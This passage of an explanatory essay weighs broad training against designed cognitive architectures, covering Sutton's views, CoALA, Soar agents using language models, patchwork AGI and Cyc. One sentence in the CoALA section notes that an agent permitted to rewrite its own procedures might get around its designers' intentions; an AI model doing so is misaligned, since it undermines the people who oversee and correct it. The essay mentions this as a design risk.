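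| Training experience | After 6 heads in 10 | After 60 heads in 100 | After 8 heads in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only rates of 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| All rates from 0 to 1 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Another million coins of the two familiar kinds would not help the narrow learner with an unfamiliar one. OpenAI Five had the same problem on a larger scale, because its 45,000 years of play covered only 16 characters. But a specialist needs less evidence within its speciality, as the last column shows. When the new coin is of a familiar kind, the narrow learner is close to the right answer after ten tosses, while the broad learner still allows for other kinds of coin.

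Broad training also helps only with the kinds of variation it included. Suppose a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails. The broad learner will keep predicting about a 0.5 chance of heads forever, because every coin it trained on had a fixed rate and independent tosses. To notice the alternation, it would have needed to train on sequences with that kind of order. Nobody can list in advance all the kinds of variety that matter for human tasks, which is a reason to want experience from the whole world instead of a chosen set of exercises.

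All this describes an ideal learner, and Sutton doubts that present methods come close. He told Patel that the standard training algorithm finds a solution to the problems it has seen, but that nothing in it favours solutions that generalise well. He thinks that when a network does generalise well, it is because researchers kept adjusting it until it did. He added that training a network on something new often damages what it had learned before. Patel objected that language models had progressed from simple sums to Olympiad mathematics. Sutton answered that nobody knows exactly what their training contained, and that finding the solution to a problem that has only one does not count as good generalisation.

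That last reply seems too strict. A method that solves one problem may fail on the next, so finding one that works for unfamiliar problems is still an achievement. But his doubt about the algorithm shows that the formula leaves out the learner, which must be able to use the opportunities for transfer that broad experience provides.

### A lifetime, a culture or evolution

The first premise refers to the experience of people, which could mean at least three things. The narrowest is what one person has experienced since birth. That experience is broad but not very large, at least in words. According to Science and Culture Today's *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?* (2026), the psychologists Gaurav Suri and James McClelland estimate that a language model learns from roughly 100,000 times as much text as a person reads in a lifetime. They add that people also learn from sight, touch and the results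 of their actions, and choose what to learn from. If human generality comes entirely from a lifetime's experience, people must learn much more from each word than the models do, or learn a great deal from these other sources.

People also learn from what others have found out. McClelland (2009), in *Is a Machine Realization of Truly Human-Like Intelligence Achievable?*, argued that families, schools and other institutions structure the experience that shapes human abilities, starting in the first months of life. He suggested that a machine might need to exploit nurturance, culture and education to reach truly human-like intelligence. He expected that reaching it would also take better algorithms, a better architecture and a better understanding of what information the environment contains.

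Hunting seals in the Arctic shows how much knowledge people can get from their culture. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whose theory Patel described to Sutton, points out that a hunter has to make the bait, find the seal and prepare the meat so that it isn't poisonous. No individual could work out every step. People developed the method over generations, and young hunters start by copying their elders. The broad experience in this case is the group's, and each member benefits from it without repeating most of the trials.

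Counting culture as experience complicates the argument, however, because hand-written rules also record what people have learned. A rule that a researcher types into Soar may contain the same fact as a textbook in a language model's training data. The researcher decides the rule's form and when it applies, whereas the language model has to work these out from the textbook and can connect the fact with everything else in its training data. Human knowledge is present in both cases, so the argument from experience depends on the system doing the learning itself.

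Evolution is the widest source of experience. Natural selection tested countless bodies and brains over hundreds of millions of years, but a child inherits only the results, as structure such as a layout of brain regions and a set of drives. Chollet would call these priors. If most of the useful breadth lies in evolution's past, then human generality comes largely from inherited architecture, and designers can hope to build something equivalent. The first premise would then support the case for designed architecture, which it was meant to oppose.

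The universal learning hypothesis holds that evolution gave the brain only a general learning mechanism, a reward system, a rough layout and a few simple innate circuits, and that experience produces nearly everything else in an adult mind. The same machinery would become a visual system if it received images and a speech recogniser if it received speech. Besides the evidence that brain regions can take over new jobs, supporters cite the limited size of the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each worth two bits, for a total of 6 billion bits. The brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, so even if the entire genome described only those connections, it would have about one bit for every 17,000 of them.

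This rules out a detailed inherited wiring diagram, but not strong inherited priors. A short rule can shape a very large structure, just as a few lines of code can specify a network with a trillion connections. A small bias in what an infant looks at may affect everything it learns afterwards. Experience alone cannot be enough, because a cat in a family home sees much of what the children see and never learns arithmetic. The children must differ from the cat in some other way, such as brain size, learning mechanism or specific innate knowledge.

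### Whether the conclusion follows

The argument has a gap, because people may owe their generality to broad experience while a machine could achieve it in some other way, as aeroplanes fly without flapping. The argument therefore also needs the premise that no one could build into a machine by hand what people get from experience.

McClelland supports that premise with a story about the card game bridge. Dave, an expert, is about to play the last hand of the evening, and it looks easy. Al, another expert, has finished at his own table, looks at everyone's cards and stays to watch. After a trick or two, Dave wonders why Al is still there. Al would have lost interest in a simple hand, so Dave concludes that there must be a hidden danger. He can think of only one, which would normally be too unlikely to worry about. He plays to guard against it and wins.

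A programmer who had heard the story could add a rule about spectators, but the next clue might be a cough, a late train or the price of the drinks. McClelland considers a more general rule that the program should always check whether anything in the situation hints at an unexpected complication. The program would then have to constantly search every possible inference from every feature of the scene, and he doubts that people do this. In 2009 he thought that even the best architectures, including ACT-R and Soar, could not use such a clue. Dave can because years among other people have taught him what boredom looks like, and this knowledge comes to mind in a card game even though he didn't learn it for card games. The story suggests but doesn't prove that nobody could write all the relevant knowledge by hand, and it gives little indication of how much experience would be enough.

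The second premise is true of most hand-built systems so far, but nothing in the idea of an architecture prevents a system from having broad experience. Soar can learn from rewards, and Rosie from conversation, so their builders could in principle expose them to far more situations. Laird leaves open whether their mechanisms could make use of that experience. In his essay, Sutton gives a stronger version of the premise, that built-in knowledge eventually inhibits further progress. If that is generally true, giving a hand-built system more experience later would not remove this limit.

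With these repairs, the conclusion is that systems whose knowledge people write by hand will not become generally intelligent. It does not apply to modules, because a designer can specify a set of modules and leave most of their content to broad training, as LeCun proposed for a machine whose basic drives are built in. Ngo objects to requiring people to specify, or even understand, what each module does and how it communicates with the rest, because he expects training to find better structures if it is free to do so. But he says explicitly that this is not an argument against modular general intelligence.

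Sutton himself designs architectures. When Patel asked how an agent could take in everything it needs to know, Sutton described four parts: a policy that chooses actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component that works out the current situation, and a model that predicts the consequences of actions. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), in which the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) summarizes a talk by Sutton, describes a design whose components all learn continually. Each learned weight has its own step size, the number that controls how far one experience can change it, and the system learns the step sizes too. Researchers can therefore follow the Bitter Lesson and still design how a system learns, as long as they don't build in what it knows.

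The argument also doesn't show that broad experience is sufficient for generality, even if it is necessary. The premises are compatible with the possibility that a plain neural network trained on unlimited text might lack something that the right structure would provide.

### The dispute over text and interaction

Researchers who agree about hand-written knowledge still disagree about whether a language model has any experience. If "experience" covers everything a system learns from, then text counts, and language models have learned from more text than any person has. Sutton uses the word more narrowly, to mean an agent acting, seeing what follows and receiving a reward.

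Sutton and David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, set out a programme on this basis in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). They expect data from an agent's own interaction with its environment to become the main source of progress. Their agents would learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, and their rewards would depend on the consequences of their actions. For example, the reward for a cake recipe could come from a user who baked the cake and reported how it tasted, rather than from a chef who rated the recipe before anyone baked it. Silver and Sutton call a reward based on the actual result "grounded". A fitness assistant could similarly learn from its user's heart rate and sleep.

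Their reason is that advice from experts can't take a system beyond what the experts appreciate. An AI that had learned to reason only from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one that had learned only from people 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by making predictions and running experiments, and a machine would have to do the same.

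In Silver and Sutton's own account, though, much of AI's breadth came from human data. Reinforcement learning systems had already mastered backgammon, Go, poker and StarCraft, but always in simulators with precise rewards, and their methods did not carry over to open-ended real-world problems. These systems had plenty of interaction but little variety. Language models then gained a much wider range of abilities from text. Silver and Sutton think these models lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves, and want to recover it while keeping the generality. They also note that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience, and people are part of that experience.

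Sutton went further in the interview with Patel later that year. He said that training on text gives a model examples of situations and what a person did in them, which an agent never gets in ordinary life. In his view, a model that learns from text can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen. It has no goal, so nothing makes one reply better than another, and it does not change when something unexpected happens. He also regards imitation as a minor part of human learning. Infants, he said, wave their hands and move their eyes with no example to follow, squirrels learn without going to school, and language is "just a small veneer on the surface". He accepted Henrich's account of the seal hunt, but called such learning a small addition to trial and error.

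Patel's main reply was that imitation gives reinforcement learning a prior to build on. An agent learns from reward only if it sometimes succeeds. If imitation has raised its success rate on a mathematics problem to one in a hundred, a thousand attempts will give it about ten successes to learn from, whereas an agent that types at random will almost certainly have none. Sutton would not call this a prior, because a prior has to be an initial belief about some truth, and predicting text does not define the right thing to say. This objection applies to pretraining on its own. Once developers reward correct answers, there is something to be right about, and what the model learned from text can help or hinder it. Sutton granted that models can have a goal in mathematics, but he regards the physical world as different, because there an agent has to discover the consequences of its actions.

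He also argued from history that starting with human knowledge need not be a mistake, but in practice has always turned out badly because researchers become attached to it. AlphaProof, a mathematical system that Silver and Sutton themselves present as a sign of the new era, fits this pattern poorly. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a later reply to Sutton, Patel called imitation continuous with reinforcement learning and complementary to it, and AlphaProof is a good example.

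"The Bitter Lesson" can support either side. Many people have used it to justify larger language models, which absorb huge amounts of computation. But Sutton told Patel that these models also build in a great deal of human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. They would then be another example of the pattern he described in 2019, in which methods built on human knowledge are eventually overtaken by more general ones.

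By 2026 Sutton was giving language models somewhat more credit. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, recorded with Javed, his former student, he estimated that they represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. No one can measure such a share, so the estimate conveys an attitude more than a finding. He had not changed his mind about where further progress would come from. He and Javed called synthetic data (computer-generated training examples) "a big mistake" because of what they call the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent can only approximate it and has to keep updating its knowledge.

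This limits what broad training can achieve in advance. Someone who starts a job learns the habits of particular colleagues and the preferences of particular clients, which no training set could have contained. Science and Culture Today reports a simpler example from Suri and McClelland. A chatbot told that Jane's sister Mary has a new baby named Allen can say who Allen's aunt is. When the conversation ends, the model retains nothing of the sentence unless the software around it has saved a record. The model can use new information temporarily, as the coin learner uses the tosses, but its connection strengths don't change.

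Developers now train language models on the models' own attempts as well as on text, which is part of what Sutton asks for. Researchers still disagree about whether an agent must keep learning throughout its working life, and whether text is a good place to begin. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thinks text is a legitimate starting point. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data is 'a big mistake'* summarises his view that the models are less like animals that grow up through experience than like ghosts distilled from human writing. Sutton is trying the alternative at Oak Lab, which he and Javed announced in July 2026. The lab plans to develop algorithms that learn in real time without storing or replaying data, according to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture is a bet against today's AI models*. Within five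 to ten years, they hope to have a trillion-parameter agent that runs on 20 watts.

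## The case for combining designed parts with broadly trained models

Hand-built architectures and language models have almost opposite weaknesses. Soar, for example, can remember, plan and learn but has limited knowledge, while a language model has the knowledge but keeps no lasting record of its own. Some researchers therefore want to combine the two, using a broadly trained model for language and common sense, and designed modules for lasting memory, planning and the ability to learn after deployment.

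### A language model inside a cognitive architecture

Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, proposed a framework called CoALA, which puts a language model at the centre of an architecture much like Soar's. They start from a similarity between language models and if-then rules. In the earliest rule systems, a rule rewrote one string of symbols as another:

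XYZ → XWZ

A language model also extends a string, producing a continuation Y of a prompt X with probability P(Y|X), so it behaves like an enormous set of rules with a probability attached to each. Cognitive architectures lost popularity in AI partly because they needed many hand-written rules and partly because they worked only in situations that logical statements could describe. A language model learns its "rules" from text and can handle anything that people put into words. But nobody can read these rules, and chance affects which one applies. Sumers and colleagues suggest that the methods researchers developed for controlling rules could also control a language model.

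CoALA has the same four kinds of memory as Soar. Sumers and colleagues illustrate them with an assistant for an online shop:

| Memory | What it holds | In the shop assistant | Can the assistant change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | The current situation and goals | The conversation so far | Yes |
| Episodic | Past experience | Each customer's purchases and earlier conversations | Yes |
| Semantic | Facts | The items for sale | No |
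| Procedural | Skills, in the model's connection strengths and in program code | Functions that search the other memories | No |

The agent's actions are external or internal. External actions affect the outside world, for example by moving a robot, replying to a person or using a website. The internal actions are retrieval, reasoning and learning. Retrieval copies something from long-term memory into working memory, reasoning uses the language model to draw conclusions from what is in working memory, and learning writes something to long-term memory. Learning can be as simple as storing a sentence, which is much quicker than retraining the model. Letting an agent rewrite its own procedures is riskier, because the agent might introduce bugs or get around its designers' intentions.

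The agent chooses each action through a decision loop. It proposes one or more actions, evaluates them, selects one and executes it, then starts again. Suppose a customer asks the shop assistant for a present under £40 to go with the scarf she bought her sister last winter.

1. The request enters working memory. The assistant retrieves last winter's order from episodic memory and finds a dark blue wool scarf.
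2. The language model reads the request together with the order and concludes that the customer wants a matching woollen accessory. This conclusion goes into working memory.
3. The assistant searches semantic memory, where it finds blue gloves for £25 and a blue hat for £45.
4. It proposes three actions: show the gloves, show the hat, or ask what the sister likes.
5. The model evaluates the proposals. The hat costs too much, and the gloves fit the request well enough to make a question unnecessary. The assistant selects the gloves and shows them.
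6. The customer buys them. At the end of the conversation, the model writes a summary, which the assistant stores in episodic memory.

When the customer returns next winter, the assistant can find out that the sister already has the gloves, although the model itself hasn't changed.

Sumers and colleagues used CoALA, a framework for describing and planning agents, to compare five existing agents, but did not build one to test it. One of the five, Voyager, plays the video game Minecraft and saves each working program as a skill. Skills can use other skills, so the one for fighting zombies can call the one for making a stone sword. Voyager explored more and handled unfamiliar tasks better with this library than without it, which is some evidence that lasting memory helps a model. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) points out a limit of storing successes: an agent that has completed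 one multi-step task does not automatically know how to do a similar new one. It also has to work out which steps depend on which others.

Agents built since then have adopted some parts of cognitive architectures more fully than others. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) compared the mechanisms of ten older architectures with those of about fifty modern systems. They graded each correspondence on a scale from a shared label to a working mechanism that experience can modify. Modern agents now have many of the old components, including memories that learn what to keep and ways to recover from failure, but they often lack the connections between components. None of the systems reviewed had Soar's full sequence from impasse to substate to new rule. Fan and Lan treat whether the old mechanisms would improve a modern agent as a question to test.

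The boundaries between types of memory are also weaker than in older architectures. Soar's architecture keeps rules, facts and episodes separate. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, reports that these are often all stored together as text and distinguished only by a tag. If the shop assistant saved a customer's remark that everything should be half price, it might later read the remark as a shop policy. By Newell's standard, then, many language agents have the parts of an architecture without the constraints that were supposed to make those parts work as a whole.

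### Soar agents that consult a language model

Soar's developers have also tried the reverse arrangement, in which Soar controls the agent and uses the language model as one of several sources of knowledge. *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2022) describes a Soar agent for a simulated office robot that learned from a language model, human instruction, its own search and its surroundings.

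A later version of the agent had to tidy a kitchen with 35 objects, put away 15 groceries and clear 12 things from a desk. It could already plan how to reach a goal, but it needed a goal for each object, such as putting a mug from the dish rack in the cupboard. A person had previously supplied these goals. In *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*, Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2024) had the agent get them from GPT-3, an early language model, instead.

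Most of the answers were useless to this particular robot. In the kitchen, over 70 percent contained unknown words, objects the agent could not see or actions it could not perform, and only 13 percent were both usable and what the user wanted. So the agent retrieved many answers and internally simulated the result of using each one. When it found a problem, it sent the answer back with a correction, for instance that it could not see a cabinet. Finally, it used the newer model GPT-4 to choose the most reasonable of the remaining answers. The table gives the percentage of goals achieved without human help.

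| Method | Kitchen | Groceries | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 52.5 | 66.7 | 35.7 |
| Wider search for answers | 50.0 | 66.7 | 21.4 |
| Wider search, GPT-4 chooses | 40.0 | 66.7 | 21.4 |
| Wider search, Soar checks and repairs | 77.5 | 77.8 | 64.3 |
| Wider search, Soar checks and repairs, GPT-4 chooses | 77.5 | 94.4 | 92.9 |

In the office, GPT-4's choice added nothing when the answers were unchecked, but it added almost 29 percentage points once Soar had removed or repaired the bad ones. The grocery task showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Goertzel's idea of cognitive synergy predicts this kind of result, since each component helped more when the other was present. In the kitchen, the choice didn't help because the agent couldn't tell clean dishes from dirty ones. When the researchers told GPT-4 to assume that dishes on the table were dirty, the success rate rose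 to 92.5 percent.

When a person also confirmed or rejected the proposed goals, the agent achieved every goal. It then repeated each task from a two-word instruction, again without a mistake and without consulting a language model. Soar had turned the goals and the plans for reaching them into permanent knowledge. This is learning after deployment, though repeating the same tasks tested memory more than transfer.

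GPT-3 is long out of date, and a current model would presumably give fewer unusable answers. But even a better model cannot learn from earlier training whether this kitchen has a cabinet or where this user keeps the cereal. The system can get those facts from a camera or by asking the user, but it then needs somewhere to store them.

*Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) describes a more ambitious plan for a robot chef. Soar would control the robot, store information about the kitchen and check the language model's answers, while the model would translate between ordinary English and forms Soar can interpret. Even "the knife" can be hard to interpret, because it may mean the one the cook used a minute ago. Lindes and Skiker wrote that their research group had so far done little to connect a language model to this particular agent.

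In both of these designs, the model stays as its developers trained it. In *Proposal for Cognitive Architecture and Transformer Integration*, Laird, Wray and colleagues consider making a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, one of Soar's memories. The transformer would train continuously on what the agent experiences. That would bring a hybrid closer to what Sutton wants, but the proposal had no results.

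### Having a model write Soar's rules

A language model can also supply knowledge as Soar rules. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *NL2GenSym* on water-jug puzzles, such as measuring out exactly 1 litre with a 5-litre jug and a 3-litre jug. The shortest solution is to fill the small jug, pour it into the large one, refill the small jug and top up the large one from it, which leaves 1 litre in the small jug.

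Their system works in a loop. One language model reads the puzzle in English, looks up relevant parts of the Soar documentation and writes a set of rules. Soar runs the rules. A second model, the critic, reads the record of the run and suggests changes, and the first model tries again. The system keeps the best rules as examples for later rounds.

Yuan and colleagues used 100 puzzles to compare the loop with a basic set of hand-written rules and with models given one attempt. With no example to follow, the models never produced a working set of rules. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved in the other conditions.

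| Source of the rules | Easy | Medium | Hard | Three jugs | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 100 | 100 | 47 | 100 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one example | 76 | 76 | 20 | 55 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, full loop | 96 | 92 | 77 | 80 | 86 |
| Qwen Max, one example | 84 | 72 | 47 | 85 | 66 |
| Qwen Max, full loop | 96 | 92 | 87 | 90 | 91 |

The loop made the larger difference in efficiency. The hand-written rules took about 27,000 decision cycles on average, while the loop's rules with Qwen took about 16. The shortest solutions averaged about eight. On one puzzle the loop produced a rule against returning to any earlier combination of water levels, and on another it learned to favour filling the smaller jug. Removing the critic lowered the success rate by 23 percentage points and brought back the very long searches.

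These results show that a model can write working knowledge for Soar when Soar tests it. They are weaker evidence that the loop can replace a human expert. The hand-written rules were deliberately simple, and an experienced programmer could have added the rule against repeating a position. The loop also received those rules as its first example, so it started with a program that already solved most of the puzzles. It could revise its work many times (17 rounds in one case), while the models in the comparison had a single attempt. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a good architecture can matter more than a larger model, since Gemini Flash in the loop beat the larger Gemini Pro without it, but extra attempts and feedback may explain part of that difference. They also acknowledge that water-jug puzzles are far simpler than most real problems, where the task may be ambiguous and the situation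 keeps changing.

### General intelligence spread over many systems

The parts of a hybrid can be separate AI systems. In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services. He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some would develop new services, so the collection could take on unfamiliar work even if no single service was generally intelligent.

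Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind develop a similar idea, patchwork AGI, in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They think general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent on its own. In their example, one agent receives a request for a financial report and divides up the work. A second agent finds news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and income figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then assembles the report, which none of them could have produced alone.

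Tomašev and colleagues expect economics to favour networks of specialised agents. The most capable model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough, and developers specialise them for particular uses. Common communication standards let agents find one another and exchange work. Nobody would have to plan the whole network, and there might be no clear moment when it became generally intelligent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, across enough different fields. Such a network could include people, as long as they did only narrow jobs and the agents set the goals.

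The financial example leaves it unclear where the generality comes from. Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents in a network may be copies of one model. If the four agents are the same language model with different tools, the network resembles a single broadly trained model with an elaborate harness. The proposal would be more distinctive if the agents had different abilities. The proposal also assumes that individual agents remain limited. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models managed only software tasks that would take a skilled person less than three hours. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. A network may still do more than its best member, but that member can now do much more of the work alone.

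A network can acquire a skill by adding a member that has it, which widens its competence without making it a more efficient learner. Someone or something must first train that member. In Drexler's model, the services that develop other services do this training, so they would have to be the efficient learners.

### Tasks that do not divide

Ngo and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah criticized Drexler's model, arguing that many tasks do not split cleanly into parts. If separate services handled a chief executive's strategy, hiring and speeches, each would need most of the information the others had. They also observed that, with enough data and computation, systems trained end to end tend to outperform systems whose parts people define. A developer who wanted the best AI chief executive would then train one system for the whole job.

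Drexler replied that broad abilities span many different tasks. A service that writes well can contribute to contracts, speeches and job advertisements, and learn from all of them, without taking charge of a company. Developers can therefore limit a service's role and still train it very broadly and end to end. This answers the charge that services must be narrow, but it doesn't show that the chief executive's decisions can be divided among them. The reply also moves Drexler's position closer to the case for broad training, because the more tasks one service covers, the less the system's generality depends on how its services are combined.

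Part of the advantage of end-to-end training is that parts can adapt to each other's quirks. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that swappable parts cannot do this. Suppose a driving system has one network that locates pedestrians and another that steers, and the first always places people a metre too close. If the two train together, the second can learn to correct for this. If an engineer then installs a more accurate detector, the steering network will still make its correction, and the car will pass a metre closer to people than it should. To make the detector replaceable, the engineer has to prevent such adjustments and hold every detector to a common standard, even where a particular pair of networks could have done better without it.

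In mathematical terms, let θ be the settings of the first part and φ the settings of the second, and let L(θ, φ) be the error of the whole system. Separate training finds some pair (θ*, φ*). End-to-end training can choose any pair, including that one, and therefore

min L(θ, φ) ≤ L(θ*, φ*)

The best possible joint system is at least as good as the separate one, but training is not guaranteed to find it, and the inequality does not show how much data finding it would take. Separate training can use examples made for each part, which may be much easier to get than examples of the whole task.

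Sumers and colleagues describe the same choice for agents that have to see. An agent can use one model to describe an image in words and another to reason about the description, but the second model then misses whatever the description leaves out. The agent can instead use a model that takes in images directly, so that it can look at a web page as a person does. Developers then find it harder to update the model's vision separately, and the agent is more tied to its kind of input.

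Words are a convenient interface between the parts of a hybrid because almost any language model can use them, so builders can replace an old model with a better one. In the Soar experiments, the agent had to make up for the poor fit between the parts while it worked, by checking and correcting the model's answers. The full method, which included these checks and corrections, used about 140,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) to learn the kitchen task, compared with 41,000 for standard prompts.

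### Would a successful hybrid vindicate design or training?

If a hybrid became generally intelligent, both sides could cite it as evidence for their view. Supporters of designed architectures would point to its memory and decision loop, and their opponents would say that such systems achieved little until someone added a broadly trained model. The kitchen robot doesn't settle the dispute, since it relied on GPT-3 for where mugs go and on Soar to detect that there was no cabinet.

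Sumers and colleagues say better models might make the designed parts unnecessary. They imagine a future model that lists its possible actions, simulates the results and keeps its whole history in a very long prompt. A later one might do all this inside its network, without writing out the steps. In 2023 they thought such extreme cases unlikely in the near future, but they expected smaller advances to change which parts mattered. For example, a model that can take in a longer prompt has less need for a separate memory.

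Researchers could test this by running several generations of models with and without the designed parts. If S(m, h) is the score of model m in harness h, the contribution of the design is

D(m) = S(m, full architecture) − S(m, minimal harness)

Both versions should have the same tools, information and computation. Otherwise, gains from extra attempts could be mistaken for gains from the architecture, as may have happened in the water-jug experiment. The tasks should also be unknown to the designers, who could otherwise build the solutions into the architecture. If D shrinks towards zero as training becomes broader, the designed parts were filling gaps that training can fill. If D stays large over several generations and many unrelated tasks, the architecture provides something that broader training has not.

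Scores near 100 percent can make this comparison misleading. If an architecture raises an old model's score from 50 to 80 percent and a new model's from 95 to 98, D falls from 30 points to 3, but the architecture removes 60 percent of the errors in both cases. Researchers would need harder tasks to find out whether its contribution had really declined.

Even if D fell to zero, the designers might have been partly right, because the newer model could have learned its own version of the memory or planning mechanism they built. In that case, a general mind would need the mechanism but could learn it without anyone designing it.

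## Why hand-built systems stayed narrow

Supporters of all three positions can agree that decades of work on hand-built systems never produced a generally intelligent one, but they disagree about whether the mechanisms were wrong or the systems had too little knowledge. These explanations can overlap, since a system may lack knowledge because it has no good way to learn.

### Eighty-four architectures and 900 projects

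*A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) estimates that about 300 cognitive architectures exist. The review examined 84 that researchers had implemented and put to some practical use, 49 of which were still active. It found more than 900 projects. Over a third of these reproduced psychological experiments, and nearly a quarter involved robots. Others included board games, models of air traffic controllers, language processing and characters for virtual reality. Very few of the architectures came from outside universities. Only one had industrial uses in robotics, including a remotely operated crane and a stamp distribution centre for the US Postal Service.

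No single system on the list was as broad as the list itself. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that most architectures could not reuse their abilities or accumulate knowledge from one task to the next. For each new task, researchers wrote a separate model or supplied a different knowledge base. The few exceptions include SPA, the architecture behind Spaun, which could perform eight unrelated tasks without being reset, and Rosie, with its 60 games.

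Many of the architectures also could perceive little of the world. Almost half had no vision. Robots that could see usually looked for something easy to recognise, such as a red ball or a soda can, and some researchers stuck barcodes on the objects. These gaps in mechanism also limit knowledge, since a system without vision cannot learn by looking.

Hand-built systems stayed narrow partly because many researchers had narrow goals. A psychologist who models how people remember a list needs the model's errors and reaction times to match people's, and has no reason to teach it anything else. Only a few architectures, including Soar, ACT-R and Sigma, explicitly aimed at general intelligence. Yet Kotseruba and Tsotsos include these when they conclude that the architectures' practical achievements were limited to a few areas and highly controlled conditions. Researchers had been calling for more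 varied and realistic tests since the early 1990s.

### Rosenbloom's split verdict

In an October 2025 comparison, Rosenbloom, who helped to create Soar, rates theories of the mind partly by their "power", the range of things they cover. For a bare architecture, he measures power by the range of abilities its mechanisms support, such as planning, learning and reasoning about its own reasoning, and he rates designed architectures higher. For a complete system, he measures it by the range of problems the system can handle, and he finds that any single language model has a huge advantage over any single cognitive system.

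Rosenbloom sees no reason in principle why a cognitive architecture could not cover as much as a language model, unless a large memory made it too slow. This seems to favour the view that hand-built systems lacked only knowledge. But he also says that people write so much of the content by hand partly because the architectures' own learning is incomplete, which would mean that the systems lacked knowledge partly because they lacked adequate learning mechanisms.

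He adds that every architecture falls short in its own way, which he considers a key reason the field never developed useful benchmarks. Language model developers can give all their models the same test because every model can at least attempt it. If someone gave 84 cognitive architectures a test of vision, conversation and planning, most couldn't attempt some part of it, so the results would be little help in judging which design was best.

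Rosenbloom wrote before the models of 2026. He thought language models mainly lacked online learning, meaning learning continuously while in use, and deliberate reasoning, including reflection on one's own thinking. He credited models that write out intermediate steps with a limited form of deliberate reasoning, and the gap in reasoning has since narrowed a great deal. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, that Levent Alpöge produced with the language model Claude. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has campaigned for years for symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he was pleased that an OpenAI system had built such models for itself while playing unfamiliar games.

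Online learning has improved less. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7 percent on those games with a harness that lets it carry forward notes it chooses. The notes help it use what it found earlier in a game, but they do not change its connection strengths, whereas Soar's chunking adds permanent rules. The advantage in mechanisms that Rosenbloom attributed to designed architectures has therefore shrunk since he wrote, and lasting learning makes up more of what remains.

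### Cyc and the breadth hypothesis

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, to try to supply the missing knowledge by hand. His earlier programs had made promising discoveries, in mathematics for example, but stalled once they had exhausted the rules of thumb he gave them. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) described two obstacles to large programs: the labour needed to build them and their brittleness when they met problems their builders had not foreseen. One of Lenat's examples of brittleness was a skin-disease program that would diagnose a rusty car with measles, because it had rules about spots but no way to distinguish a car from a patient.

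Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of programs based on expert knowledge, proposed the breadth hypothesis, which holds that intelligent behaviour in unexpected situations often requires falling back on more general knowledge or drawing an analogy with a distant subject. For example, a plumber facing an unfamiliar heating system can still reason that water runs downhill, or compare a sticking valve to a sticking door. The hypothesis resembles the first premise of the argument from broad experience, but it concerns what a system knows rather than how it acquired that knowledge. Lenat expected people to enter the first large body of knowledge, and Cyc then to learn the rest by reading and running its own experiments.

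The knowledge they wrote down was mostly too obvious to appear in print. Lenat (1995) gives examples: people have to be awake to eat, their noses are usually visible but their hearts are not, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Encyclopedias leave such facts out, but readers need them to understand much of the text.

In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice that effort. Cyc contained about a million assertions by 1994 and 24.5 million by 2017. One later estimate puts the total at 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Lenat's estimate of the effort was about right, but Cyc ended up with around a hundred times as many entries as he had thought necessary (though rules and assertions are not quite equivalent), without the expected take-off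 in learning.

Cyc could still draw conclusions a narrower program would have missed. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc found a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier, and Cyc inferred that they knew each other. Lenat had wanted Cyc to have this sort of background knowledge. But for each new use, the company behind Cyc interviewed experts and went through documents to add what the system needed. Thirty years of accumulated common sense made new subjects easier to add, but Cyc still couldn't master them by itself.

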